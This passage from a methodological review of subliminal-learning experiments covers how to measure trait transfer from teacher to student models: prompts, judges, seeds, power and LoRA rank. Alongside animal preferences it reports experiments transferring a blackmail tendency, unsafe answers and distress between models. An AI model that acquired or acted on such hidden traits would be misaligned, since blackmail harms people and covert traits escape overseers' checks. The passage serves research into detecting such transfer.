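The speed of the decline may not be typical. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because most of their output passed the filter, which gave the first students more data to learn from. The results also cannot show whether the trait would eventually disappear or settle at a low level.

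### Dependence on the test prompt

The wolf experiment described at the start shows how much a single setting can matter. In the full experiment, Nief and colleagues trained and tested students with three system prompts. The table gives the share of answers containing "wolf" at LoRA rank 32. The baseline share for the untrained model was 8.9%.

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
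|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | **50.4%** | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT" | 0.7% | 13.0% | **95.7%** |
| None | 2.3% | **16.0%** | 18.8% |

The highest figure in each column comes from the student trained with the matching prompt. The other figures depend far more on the test prompt than on the training prompt. When tested with the ChatGPT prompt, the two mismatched students named wolves in about 19% of answers. That is twice the reported baseline, but it may be how often Qwen names wolves when told that it is ChatGPT. Researchers therefore need to measure separate baselines for each test prompt, using both the untrained model and the control student.

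Nief and colleagues also found where in the prompt the effect arises by enabling and disabling the LoRA add-on at individual tokens while the student wrote its answer. For cats and eagles, enabling it only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the preference, and disabling it only there removed most of the preference. The students had tied the preference to text that appeared in every training example.

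A matching prompt does not always give the highest rate of the trait. When Nief and colleagues moved the system prompt's text to the start of the user's message for the test, students of owl-loving teachers named owls in 52.4% of answers at rank 64, compared with 21.4% when the text stayed in the system prompt.

A fair test runs the student with the system prompt used in training, with no system prompt, and with the system prompt that users of the finished model will get. In each condition, researchers should ask many differently worded questions that are new to both the teacher and the student. If the trait is a preference, they should also ask opposite questions, such as the student's least favourite animal, and include everyday requests unrelated to the trait. No prompt should name the trait. Researchers should report the results for each system prompt separately, since averaging results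 such as 50% and 13% would hide the difference between them.

### Faults that imitate or hide transfer

Fine-tuning can damage a student so badly that its answers reveal little about its traits. If a student writes "cat" over and over, a keyword count will record a strong preference for cats. Damage can also hide a trait. When Vo and colleagues steered the original model strongly towards a simple owl direction, the measured owl rate collapsed because the broken text no longer matched the keyword.

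Experimenters can score coherence separately from the trait and set a minimum in advance. In their number experiments, Feng and colleagues kept only learning rates at which at least 90% of a student's answers were prose. Of those, they reported the one that gave the strongest trait, which favours lucky runs. They also tried choosing the learning rate by how well the student predicted unseen number lists, which avoids this bias. Control students need to meet the same coherence minimum.

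A student that answers ordinary questions coherently may not do so on a difficult test. In one experiment meant to transfer a tendency to blackmail from Gemma to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the student answered familiar prompts coherently, but 28 of its 60 answers to the blackmail scenario broke down into gibberish or stray formatting codes. Its blackmail rate of at most 3% is therefore weak evidence of how inclined it is to blackmail.

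An answer can also be readable without answering the question. Van der Weijden and colleagues had a Llama model sort each answer as valid, a refusal, something else, or impossible to classify. They chose a judge from outside the model families under test so it would not favour its own kind of writing. The sorting revealed the drop in Qwen's share of valid answers about animals, from about 99% to about half.

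With so many invalid answers, the measured preference depends on whether the denominator includes them. If a student names the panda in 20% of all answers and only half of its answers are valid, it names the panda in 40% of the valid ones. The first figure is closer to what a user would experience, while the second may be closer to the student's preference among animals. But the second figure can mislead if the questions that still get valid answers are unusual, so researchers should report both figures and the valid-answer rate.

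Experimenters also need a rule for answers that mention the trait without choosing it. Kim and Choi counted an answer as direct only if its first word was one of the two animal names, and treated everything else as an echo. In one Llama experiment, training changed which animal the student mentioned first but not its direct choices, so counting every mention would have wrongly suggested that training changed the student's choice.

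Refusals need a separate category because a student that refuses less often will name every politician more often. Suppose the control student declines to name a politician 25% of the time and the trait student never declines. If the extra answers follow the same pattern as the old ones, each politician's rate is multiplied by 1/0.75, so it rises by about a third. A larger rise needs another explanation. Comparing each politician's share of non-refusals also corrects for this, but it assumes that the student would have answered the refused questions like the rest.

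Longer responses give a trait more chances to appear. If each sentence has a 1% chance of containing a distressed remark, about 10% of ten-sentence answers will contain one, and about 26% of thirty-sentence answers. Training can easily change length this much. In the blackmail experiment with the small Llama model, the trained student's reasoning was about three times as long as the untrained model's.

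The study of distress passing from Gemma to Qwen corrected for answer length by dividing the scores by the number of characters. This is a useful check, but it can overcorrect when the judge scores only the worst passage, because the worst passage in a text three times as long is not usually three times as bad. Cutting all answers to the same length before judging avoids this problem, unless the trait tends to appear late.

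### Errors by the judge

Simple keyword rules produce both false negatives and false positives. Nief and colleagues report that students of wolf-loving teachers often named the wolverine, and that students of dragonfly-loving teachers often liked bees. A search for the exact name misses both kinds of answer, since even "wolverine" does not contain "wolf", though it is debatable whether they should count. The same search counts an answer that mentions a wolf only to state a preference for something else.

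Vo and colleagues checked their keyword rule by having a human and seven language models judge 340 answers without being told which student had written each one. The human's labels matched the rule's on all 340, and the models' majority label matched on 339. But only 15 of the answers came from tenth-generation students without the system prompt, where the rule had found no owls. For those students, the check cannot exclude a miss rate of up to 20%. An audit should sample most heavily from the groups where the conclusion depends on the judge having missed nothing.

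Traits such as deception or distress usually need a model as the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having humans label some of the same answers to estimate two quantities: the judge's sensitivity q₁ (the share of true cases it flags) and its specificity q₀ (the share of other cases it passes). If the true rate is θ, then

observed rate = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ),

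which gives

θ = (observed rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose a judge flags 90% of distressed answers and wrongly flags 2% of calm ones. A student that gives distressed answers 5% of the time will score 6.4%, and a control that never gives them will score 2%. The formula recovers the true rates of 5% and 0%.

The correction is only as good as the human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to models that recommend products and films. On the film data, the specificity estimate rested on three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The confidence interval for the corrected rate should therefore account for the uncertainty in q₁ and q₀.

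If the judge's error rates are the same for both students, its errors shrink the measured difference between them but cannot create one. In the example above, a true difference of 5 points appears as 4.4. But unequal error rates can create a false difference. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of the trait student's calm answers and 2% of the control's, perhaps because the trait student writes more dramatically, the experiment will show a 3-point effect where none exists. Researchers should therefore have humans label answers from both students without knowing which student wrote them or what the judge decided.

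Reading the flagged answers also helps catch false positives. In the blackmail test with the small Llama model, one apparent case of blackmail turned out to be the student writing as another character, who was threatening his mistress.

### Naming one primary measure

If a researcher uses five independent measures, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one will give a false positive 23% of the time. The risk is lower if the measures are related, but a researcher who can also choose among several system prompts, answer forms and denominators has far more than five chances to find an effect. The contradictory results for rudeness show that even the direction of an effect can depend on such choices.

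The remedy is to name one primary measure in advance, along with its prompts, sampling settings and rule for invalid answers. Kim and Choi chose the preference margin at the end of training and corrected for testing it in 46 combinations. They treated the reward interventions as secondary and most analyses of mechanism as descriptive. Other measures can still help explain the primary result, but they should not replace it when that result is disappointing.

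For a claim about mechanism, the probability of the trait answer is usually the best primary measure. It can detect changes too small to alter many answers, and unlike a probe, it doesn't require the researcher to guess the right internal direction. If the claim is about a particular internal change, a probe is the natural choice, but the experiment also needs a decoy direction and an intervention, such as steering, to show that the change can affect behaviour.

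A claim about deployed behaviour needs written answers of normal length, sampled with the settings and system prompt that users will get. Refusals and broken answers count toward the total, because users will get those too. Measured this way, the tenth-generation owl students show the trait in about one answer in five with Qwen's default system prompt, and in none of the 180 answers sampled without it. A developer who plans to remove the prompt could report the second figure, but should not assume the trait is gone, because putting the prompt back restores it.

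## Seeds, effect-size thresholds and statistical power

Amjith and colleagues trained three students on numbers from a cat-hating teacher, then sampled 250 answers from each about which animal it hates. One student named a cat in 60% of its answers, and the other two did so in 0% and 0.4%.

The average is 20%. Treating the 750 answers as independent gives a 95% interval of 17% to 23%, which contains none of the three students' rates. An interval calculated from those three rates runs from below 0% to above 100%. It is useless as an estimate, but it correctly reflects how little we can predict about a fourth student from three that differ this much.

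### Why the student is the unit

Transfer happens when a student model trains on a teacher's data, so each training run counts as one observation, no matter how many answers the student gives.

Suppose five students give 5,000 answers each and name the owl in 20% of them overall. If all 25,000 answers were independent, the standard error would be √(0.2 × 0.8 / 25,000), or 0.25 percentage points. But suppose the students' true rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then, approximately,

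(standard error)² = σ²/n + p(1 − p)/N,

where σ is the spread between students, n the number of students, p the average rate and N the total number of answers. The first term alone gives 10/√5, or about 4.5 points, which is 18 times the naive figure. The second term hardly matters. With only 100 answers per student, the standard error would be 4.8 points, so the other 24,500 answers bought almost nothing.

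The questions are also a sample if 50 wordings stand in for all the ways a user might ask. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) groups related questions into clusters and uses them to calculate the standard error. On one reading test, this standard error was about three times as large as the one calculated by treating every question as independent. A hundred answers to the same question also form a cluster.

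Miller also shows that the benefit of repeated answers shrinks quickly. In an example with right-or-wrong scores and questions of evenly spread difficulty, sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Using the token probabilities achieves the full two-thirds reduction without repeats. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes the model favour its most likely answers, is a bad substitute because it can change the average score and increase the variation between questions.

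Miller's formulas compare two finished models, so they leave out the variation between training runs, which is often the larger source of uncertainty. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one LoRA recipe, changing only the seed, and the results varied about twice as much as the usual error bar implied. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), resampling the test problems gave an interval of 0.46 to 0.79 for one ratio, while the ratio ranged from 0.55 to 1.53 across three training seeds.

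Ignoring variation between seeds can produce a finding that disappears when the experiment is repeated. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that a somewhat larger training set reduced an error measure by 1 percentage point, with an interval that excluded zero. All of those models had been trained with seed 42. Averaged over three new seeds, the measure was flat across training-set sizes.

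The spread between seeds isn't always large. When blackmail passed from Gemma to a Nemotron student, the rate ranged from 21% to 31% across three training seeds, with 150 trials for each. Sampling error alone gives each rate a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the students may hardly have differed. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned models on standard language tasks with five seeds and found a variance in accuracy of 18.22 on one task and 0.07 on another. Researchers therefore have to estimate the spread for their own trait, model and measure rather than rely on an estimate from another experiment.

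### What changes when the seed changes

The seeds in a "five seeds" experiment can vary the training run, the dataset, or both. In the reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues, the seed set the starting values of the LoRA weights and the order of the training examples. Every run for a given trait used the same 10,000 number sequences, which the teacher had generated with seed 42. Nief and colleagues generated six datasets per trait and found that the dataset seed explained most of the variation in transfer, while the training seed explained little.

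The intervals in the reproduction measure how reliably these particular panda sequences produce a preference for pandas. They leave out how reliably a panda-loving teacher would produce such sequences, which may be the largest source of variation. This omission weakens conclusions about single traits, including the puzzling declines for the elephant, the dog and the tiger, which might not recur with fresh data. It matters less for the paper's main claim that transfer occurs across many traits, since each trait had its own dataset.

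The precision of an experiment depends on how many datasets it uses and how many training runs it does on each. As a hypothetical example, suppose results have a standard deviation of 9 points between datasets and 4 points between training runs on the same dataset. With D datasets and T training runs on each, the squared standard error of the average is 9²/D + 4²/(DT).

| Design | Students trained | Standard error from the spread observed | True standard error |
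|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dataset, 5 training seeds | 5 | 1.8 | 9.2 |
| 5 datasets, 1 training seed each | 5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 5 datasets, 5 training seeds each | 25 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The first two designs train the same number of students, but the second halves the error and estimates it correctly. The third takes five times as much training and gains almost nothing. Unless generating data is very expensive, the sensible default is to generate a new dataset for every student and change both seeds together. A few repeats on the same dataset are worth adding only to measure how much each source of variation contributes.

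The teacher can also be a source of variation. Kim and Choi trained Llama students under eight fine-tuned judges that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Some judges' scores were better aligned than others' with the student's preference before training. This alignment predicted transfer, with a correlation of 0.65 across 48 combinations of judge and animal pair. Training twenty students under one judge can therefore establish that judge's effect, but a claim about sloth-loving judges in general needs several such judges.

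Changing the seed may also leave some sources of randomness fixed. In the experiments on distress passing from Gemma to Qwen, changing the seed did not at first change the LoRA's starting values, so a separate check had to vary those as well. Reports should list which of these each seed changed: the teacher's fine-tuning, the prompts, the teacher's sampling, the LoRA's starting values, and the order of the examples.

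### Power and the minimum detectable effect

An experiment's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when there is a true effect of a given size. Its minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect it can detect with a chosen power, usually 80%. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) estimated both for published language research and found that underpowered comparisons were common. On three widely used benchmarks, the typical claimed improvement was smaller than the minimum detectable effect.

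For students trained in pairs, one under each teacher, the quantity that matters is the spread of the differences between the two students in a pair. If s is that spread and n the number of pairs, a two-sided test at the 5% level has a minimum detectable effect of roughly

2.8 × s/√n.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% test, and 0.84, for 80% power. With 40 pairs, Kim and Choi's formula gives a smallest detectable effect of 0.44 times the spread. The formula is too optimistic for small experiments, where the spread also has to be estimated from only a few pairs. The table therefore uses the exact calculation for a t-test, assuming a spread of 10 percentage points. The last column is for a different test, explained below.

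| Seed pairs | Minimum detectable effect (points) | Smallest possible p in a sign-flip test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 14 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 12 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 6.6 | 0.000002 |
| 40 | 4.5 | below 0.000001 |

Five pairs are plenty to detect an effect as large as the one where 78% of answers named Trump, but they would detect a true effect of 5 points only about 14% of the time. As the section on choosing traits explained, the effects that reach significance in such an experiment will be exaggerated, and Card and colleagues point out that some will have the wrong sign.

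*Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) gives an example of low statistical power. In a noisy environment, a test with five seeds found no significant difference between a new training method and four other methods. A simulation based on those seeds showed that, if the other methods' true worst-case scores were 1.5 times the new method's, the test would detect the difference 33% of the time with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen. When the test was run with fifteen seeds, the new method differed significantly from all four.

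Card and colleagues recommend this kind of simulation whenever no simple formula fits. The researcher assumes an effect and a spread, simulates thousands of experiments, runs the planned test on each, and counts how many are significant in the right direction. The assumed effect should not come from the result being analyzed. Calculating power from the observed effect adds no information, because a result with p = 0.05 exactly will always appear to have had a power of about 50%.

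### Planning the number of pairs

Turned round, the formula gives the number of pairs for a chosen effect δ:

n = (2.8 × s/δ)².

To detect 5 points with a spread of 10, this gives 32 pairs, or 34 after the correction for small samples, which means training 68 students. The reproduction by van der Weijden and colleagues took about 518 hours of computing on consumer graphics cards for roughly 1,094 runs, each with its own data generation, training and testing. At that rate, 68 runs would take about 32 hours, so there is seldom a good reason to stop at five with models of this size.

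The difficult input to estimate is s. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests using a pilot of about ten seeds. Ten seeds still leave a lot of uncertainty, and smaller pilots leave much more. If six runs show a spread of 10 points, the true spread could plausibly be from 6 to 25, and because the formula squares it, the number of pairs required could vary about fifteenfold. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) estimated from six runs that one comparison needed 94 seeds, and it advises reading that figure as more than anyone will train. It is safer to plan for a spread somewhat larger than the pilot's.

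A researcher who can't train more students can sometimes reduce the variation in the difference between paired students instead. If each student's score has a standard deviation of 10 points and the two scores are uncorrelated, their difference has a standard deviation of about 14 points. If shared starting weights, prompts and seeds give the scores a correlation of 0.5, that figure falls to 10, and the experiment needs half as many pairs for the same power.

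*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained in simulated grid worlds, works out where additional effort helps by splitting the variance of a paired difference into three parts: variation between seeds, variation from seeds doing unusually well on particular test items, and random variation between attempts. More items shrink the last two parts, more attempts per item shrink only the last, and only more seeds shrink the first. For animal preferences, the items are questions and the attempts are sampled answers, so a researcher with 100 answers to each of 50 questions should nearly always use the next hour of computing to train another student from a new seed.

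Researchers should fix the number of pairs before they see any results. A researcher who tests at the 5% level after 8 pairs, finds nothing, adds 8 more and tests again has a false-positive rate of about 8%. Kim and Choi ran between 8 and 28 pairs per combination, but they gave more pairs to the combinations whose pre-training measurements suggested low power. They also tested the additional pairs separately as a check.

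### When five pairs cannot be enough

A t-test assumes that the differences between pairs roughly follow a bell curve. Results of 60%, 0.4% and 0% from three students plainly don't, and five or six values are too few to check whether they do. The sign-flip test, which Kim and Choi used, doesn't need this assumption.

If the teacher's trait makes no difference, then swapping the labels of the two students in a pair would only reverse the sign of their difference. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs, all equally likely. The p-value is the share of those patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the one observed. Even when all five differences favour the teacher's trait, the observed pattern and its mirror image both count, so the smallest possible two-sided p is

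2/2ⁿ = 2/32 = 0.0625.

With five pairs, a two-sided test can therefore never reach p = 0.05, however large the effect. With six pairs, it can reach p = 0.031, but only if all six differences have the same sign. A one-sided test can reach 0.031 with five pairs, but it can never establish a reversal, and reversals do occur in this literature.

Correcting for tests of several traits increases the number of pairs an experiment needs. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 46 tests, the threshold becomes 0.05/46, or about 0.0011, and a sign-flip test needs at least 11 pairs to produce a p-value below that.

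### Choosing a threshold

The loosest common standard is to count any difference with p below 0.05 as transfer. This is reasonable for a single trait named in advance, but across 46 combinations in which nothing transferred, it would produce about 2.3 false positives on average.

One of the two main ways to control these errors is to limit the chance of even a single false positive. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* does this with Holm's method, which is less conservative than Bonferroni's, when testing whether transfer favours related traits. In each of 30 experiments, the paper compared the real groups of related traits with random groups of the same sizes, and all 30 results remained significant after correction (p below 0.013).

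The other approach, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared positive. To keep that share to at most 10%, the researcher sorts the 46 p-values, finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most k × 0.10/46, and declares the k results with the smallest p-values positive. A result's q-value is the lowest limit at which it would still be declared positive.

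Kim and Choi called transfer established if the two-sided p was below 0.05 and q, computed across the 46 combinations, was below 0.10. The eighteenth result mentioned earlier passed only because of this looser q threshold; the other 17 also had a q below 0.05. The q threshold is easier to meet when many effects are real. The smallest p possible with eight pairs is about 0.008, but a combination that was the only success would need a p of about 0.0022. A combination with eight pairs could therefore pass only if at least three others had p-values as small. Every established combination had at least 16 pairs.

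Benjamini–Hochberg is also usually justified only when the tests are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. Because their combinations shared models, question templates and seed numbers, Kim and Choi also applied a version that holds under any form of dependence. Its threshold is about 4.4 times as strict for 46 tests, and 10 of the 18 results survived. Those ten are the safest individual findings, but the evidence that transfer occurs at all holds under either correction.

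Van der Weijden and colleagues made no correction for the number of traits, which is defensible because their conclusions concern only the whole set. But the significance test should then run across traits, with the trait as the unit of analysis. Qwen's ten animals gave at most seven increases against three decreases. A test of direction alone would give a p of about 0.34 for that split, so the evidence has to come from the size of the increases and from the other traits and models.

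Trying several training settings and reporting the best is another form of multiple testing. Feng and colleagues chose the best learning rate and averaged many of their results over only two or three seeds. Suppose five learning rates all produce the same true transfer, and each measured average has a standard error of 5 points. The best of the five will then be about 6 points too high on average. This bias can't explain the gap they found between full fine-tuning (3%) and a rank-1 add-on (87%), but it could easily create a difference of a few points between neighbouring ranks. Choosing the learning rate on one set of seeds and measuring the trait on another removes the bias.

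Some papers use thresholds based on the spread between seeds. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* calculates that two single runs must differ by 2.77 times the spread between runs before the difference exceeds seed noise, so a spread of 10 points requires a difference of about 28. The same threshold helps interpret studies that trained one student per condition. In the experiment with steered Llama and Qwen teachers, one Qwen student gave unsafe answers 60% of the time and its control 6%, which would be convincing unless the spread between students is more than about 19 points. The Llama student exceeded its control by 3 points, which would be convincing only if the spread is about 1 point or less.

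*A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), a fluid-dynamics paper, trains every model with three seeds and counts a difference as significant if it exceeds twice the pooled standard deviation. This threshold is close to an ordinary 5% test with three seeds per condition, but it would be far too strict with twenty, because adding seeds shrinks the standard error but not the standard deviation.

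### Effects large enough to matter

These thresholds don't measure whether an effect is large enough to matter. Kim and Choi give the example of a transfer score of 0.035, which is typical of their established results. At that score, the ratio between the probabilities of the two animal names differs by a factor of e^0.07, or about 1.07, between the paired students. As with the warblers and slugs, a change of that size amounts to less than 2 percentage points. Their smallest established effect, 0.0107, changes the ratio by about 2%.

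Such results are important for Kim and Choi's question of whether a preference can pass through a judge's scores at all. A developer deciding whether to replace a judge would want to know whether the effect is large enough to change that decision. The smallest effect that would change it is the smallest effect of interest, and researchers should set it before anyone sees the data. Statistics can't determine this threshold, because it depends on the trait's consequences. An increase of 1 percentage point in favourite-owl answers would bother nobody, but the same increase in blackmail would mean 10,000 more cases in every million comparable situations.

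The researcher can use the smallest effect of interest to interpret a result's confidence interval. The examples below set that threshold at 5 points.

| 95% interval for transfer (points) | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 6 to 14 | Transfer occurs and is large enough to matter |
| 2 to 11 | Transfer occurs, but may or may not be large enough to matter |
| 1 to 4 | Transfer occurs, but is too small to matter |
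| −2 to 3 | Any transfer is too small to matter |
| −3 to 12 | The experiment has not settled the question |

The results in the first three rows are statistically significant and those in the last two are not, but a developer would make the same decision based on the third row as on the fourth. Using the smallest effect of interest to plan the number of pairs makes the result in the last row less likely.

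### Evidence that an effect is absent

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that nothing transferred. To support that conclusion, the researcher has to rule out every effect large enough to matter, which an equivalence test is designed to do. Its null hypothesis is that the effect is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, in either direction, and the researcher must reject both possibilities at the 5% level. If the smallest effect of interest is 5 points, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and +5 points.

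Suppose the smallest effect that matters is 5 points, and 20 pairs show an average difference of 1 point with a standard deviation of 10. The 90% confidence interval runs from −2.9 to 4.9, so the result just passes the equivalence test. With five pairs and the same average and standard deviation, the interval would run from −8.5 to 10.5, and the researcher could not exclude an effect of 10 points, twice the smallest that matters.

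If the true effect is exactly zero, an experiment with 20 pairs would pass such a test only about 39% of the time, and reaching 80% takes about 36 pairs. A developer who worries only about an increase can instead check that a one-sided upper confidence limit is below 5 points, which takes about 26 pairs for the same 80% chance of passing.

For rare behaviour, the count is often zero, and the usual formula for a standard error then gives zero as well, which is absurd. The correct upper limit comes from asking how high the true rate p could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no cases in n independent trials:

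(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If an event never occurs in n independent trials, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its true rate at about 3/n. A student that never blackmails in 300 trials of a scenario could therefore still have a true rate as high as 1% in that scenario. Lowering that bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials.

The limit applies only to the student that the researcher tested. If the 300 trials came from three students, the limit would apply to the average rate of those three, and would be little help in predicting the rate of a fourth. The same formula works for students if each student counts as one trial. If ten students all fail to acquire a trait, up to 26% of students trained in the same way might still acquire it. With only two students, the limit is 78%. If Amjith and colleagues had trained only the two students that almost never named a cat as a hated animal,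 just one of their 500 answers would have been a cat, and they would have missed the student that named one 60% of the time.

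## When a negative result is informative

An equivalence test can show that a student model hardly changed, but not why. The trait may be unable to pass between the two models, or something else in the experiment may have kept it from showing. To conclude that the trait does not transfer, a researcher has to rule out at least six other explanations.

| Other explanation | What would exclude it |
|---|---|
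| Weak teacher | The teacher clearly shows the trait, and the trait changes the carrier data |
| Poorly tuned training | The result holds at several learning rates and lengths of training |
| Too little data | The result holds with many times more distinct examples |
| Incapable student | The student can carry out the behaviour when a prompt asks for it |
| Insensitive measure | The same test finds the trait in a model known to have it |
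| Too few seeds | The confidence interval excludes every effect large enough to matter |

Suppose a researcher gives a trait a 50% chance of transferring, then runs an experiment with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. After a null result, the probability that the trait transfers falls to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.95), or 17%. But the 80% figure is correct only if having too few seeds is the only possible reason for missing a real transfer. If each of the other five explanations independently has a 10% chance of being true, there is only a 59% chance that all five are false. The experiment's chance of detecting transfer is then about 49%, and a null result lowers the probability of transfer only to about 35%.

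A positive control can rule out several of these explanations at once. The researcher takes a trait already known to transfer, such as a love of cats, and runs it through the same training and testing. If that trait reaches the student and the trait under study does not, the training and the test questions basically work. However, this only shows that the experiment can detect effects about as large as the control's. An experiment that easily detects a student naming Trump in 78% of answers could still miss a shift of 2 percentage points.

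Some experiments fail before any student is trained. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* describes a pilot in which Qwen teachers had to write lists of ten symbols drawn from 100 unusual tokens. None of the 576 replies followed the instruction, so there was nothing to train on. Training students directly on the teacher's probabilities for the 100 tokens avoided the problem, and preferences for animals then spread to related animals. The pilot failed because Qwen couldn't follow the format, not because the tokens couldn't carry a trait.

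### The dispute over LoRA rank

Nief and colleagues called subliminal learning a LoRA artifact because, in their experiments, it depended heavily on the LoRA rank. The table gives the share of Qwen students' answers that contained the teacher's animal.

| Animal | Untrained | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | **39.0%** | 12.3% | 10.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.8% |
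| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | **50.4%** | 46.3% | 37.1% | 22.0% | 10.3% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | **21.4%** | 13.5% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 35.3% | **71.9%** | 29.3% | 6.5% |

Every row rises and then falls, with the peak at a different rank for each animal. The dolphin showed no effect at any rank, and full fine-tuning produced no transfer. If the full fine-tuning result held generally, a developer could avoid the problem by not using LoRA.

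All these students trained at the same learning rate, 0.0002, on 10,000 examples each. A reply posted in July 2026 varied both. It reproduced the rise and fall at the original learning rate. But when each rank was given its best learning rate, counting only students that a judge model found coherent, the low-rank students did pick up the trait. Students trained at rank 256 or with full fine-tuning still didn't pick it up at any learning rate tested.

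A rough calculation shows why low ranks need a higher rate. In the LoRA add-on, (α/r)BA, the product BA is a sum of r separate contributions. The Adam optimiser moves each weight by about the learning rate η at every step, almost regardless of the size of the gradient, so early in training the sum grows roughly in proportion to ηr. The change in the model is then proportional to

(α/r) × ηr = αη.

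When α is fixed, one learning rate suits every rank. But both teams set α equal to the rank, so at the same learning rate, a rank-2 adapter changed the model only about a quarter as fast as a rank-8 one. The rank-2 students had probably just not changed enough.

High-rank students had failed to pick up the trait because they had too little data. With 250,000 examples, students at every LoRA rank picked up a preference for owls or dogs, and full fine-tuning approached the same level of transfer as the data grew to a million examples. The pattern was the same in direct questions, short stories and answers to everyday prompts. The team also trained students on pairs, with the teacher's number list as the preferred answer and the original model's list as the rejected one. Students trained on about 26,000 pairs stayed near the baseline at every rank, while those trained on about 250,000 pairs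 picked up the trait at every rank.

A repeated sampling seed complicates the comparison between dataset sizes. The team's two smaller cat datasets came from a release by Blank and colleagues, whose code had accidentally used the same seed for each of about 30,000 requests. The prompts differed, but every reply started from the same random state, which made the first numbers less varied. Their entropy was 6.7 bits, equivalent to about 100 equally likely numbers (2^6.7), against 9.6 bits, or nearly 800 numbers (2^9.6), in freshly generated data. Moving from the released data to the team's own larger datasets therefore increased variety as well as size. The repeated seed may also have contributed to Blank and colleagues' failure to get transfer from full fine-tuning. It is less likely to explain Nief and colleagues' null result, since they generated their own data with six different seeds.

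Much of the original finding still holds. The measurements were right for the settings used, and full fine-tuning on 10,000 number lists doesn't seem to transfer the animal preference. But the low end of the curve was mostly due to the learning rate, and the general claim that transfer disappears under full fine-tuning is false. Developers often train on far more than 10,000 of a teacher's outputs, so they can't rely on full fine-tuning to prevent transfer.

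Higher ranks do not always transfer less. The reply describes a small OLMo model trained on ordinary preference pairs, selected for how well they agreed with an owl-loving teacher. The model mentioned owls more often in stories and everyday answers as rank increased, although its one-word answers about favourite animals did not follow the same trend. The researchers have no explanation for the increase with rank.

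The reply did not address the other half of the original paper, which covered the dependence on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues also found that the preference vanished when they trained and tested without the chat template, the fixed markers that separate one speaker's turn from the next. It is an open question whether a million examples would weaken this dependence on context.

The teacher's sampling temperature could also create a false null. The cat preference transferred best when the teacher always wrote the most likely number, while the eagle preference transferred best at a higher temperature. Using one temperature for both would therefore weaken the transfer of at least one.

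Studies also disagree about whether transfer depends on the optimiser. Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain gradient descent, but Nief and colleagues report about as much transfer with it as with Adam, on the same Qwen model. The reason is unclear, but plain gradient descent usually needs a very different learning rate from Adam, so tuning is an obvious possible explanation here too.

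### How the result changes with the amount of data

In August 2026, Dong and colleagues measured how transfer grows with the number of training examples. They made teachers that each preferred one of 16 animals or one of 16 plants, trained students on different amounts of the teachers' number lists, and compared each student with a control whose teacher had no preference. They counted the teachers whose own trait gained more than any of the 15 alternatives. For animals, the count rose from 2 of 16 with 1,000 examples to 14 of 16 with 40,000. For plants, it rose from 2 of 16 with 10,000 examples to 11 of 16 with 100,000.

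Many of the students trained on little data had still changed. A teacher that loved tigers could produce a student that leaned towards lions, and one that loved dolphins could produce a student that leaned towards whales. Several plant preferences became a preference for ferns or roses. Some of these results would look like nulls if the experiment measured only the teacher's own trait. With more data, the students usually moved towards the teacher's actual preference.

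More data normally means more training, so Dong and colleagues kept the amount of training fixed and varied the number of distinct examples. Each student in the next table trained for 18,750 updates on about 300,000 examples, counting repeats, and some trained on the same examples many times. The trait score is the gap in log-probability between the teacher's trait and the alternatives.

| Distinct examples | Passes through the data | Improvement on the number task | Trait score |
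|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| 20,000 | 15 | 1.09 | 6.7 |
| 60,000 | 5 | 1.17 | 7.4 |

Going from 10,000 to 20,000 distinct examples more than tripled the trait score but made the students only slightly better at the number task. A student can therefore learn to imitate its teacher's number lists quite well and still have seen too few different lists to pick up the trait. This shortage would be hard to detect from the training loss.

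One explanation is that new examples supply more of the rare positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Dong and colleagues tested this by excluding from the training loss the first position in each example where the teacher departed from the original model. The trait score fell from 2.0 to 1.1 with 10,000 examples and from 8.5 to 7.1 with 60,000. The excluded positions clearly contribute to the trait score, but it still rose steeply with more examples when they were left out. Later positions of the same kind remained in the training loss, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

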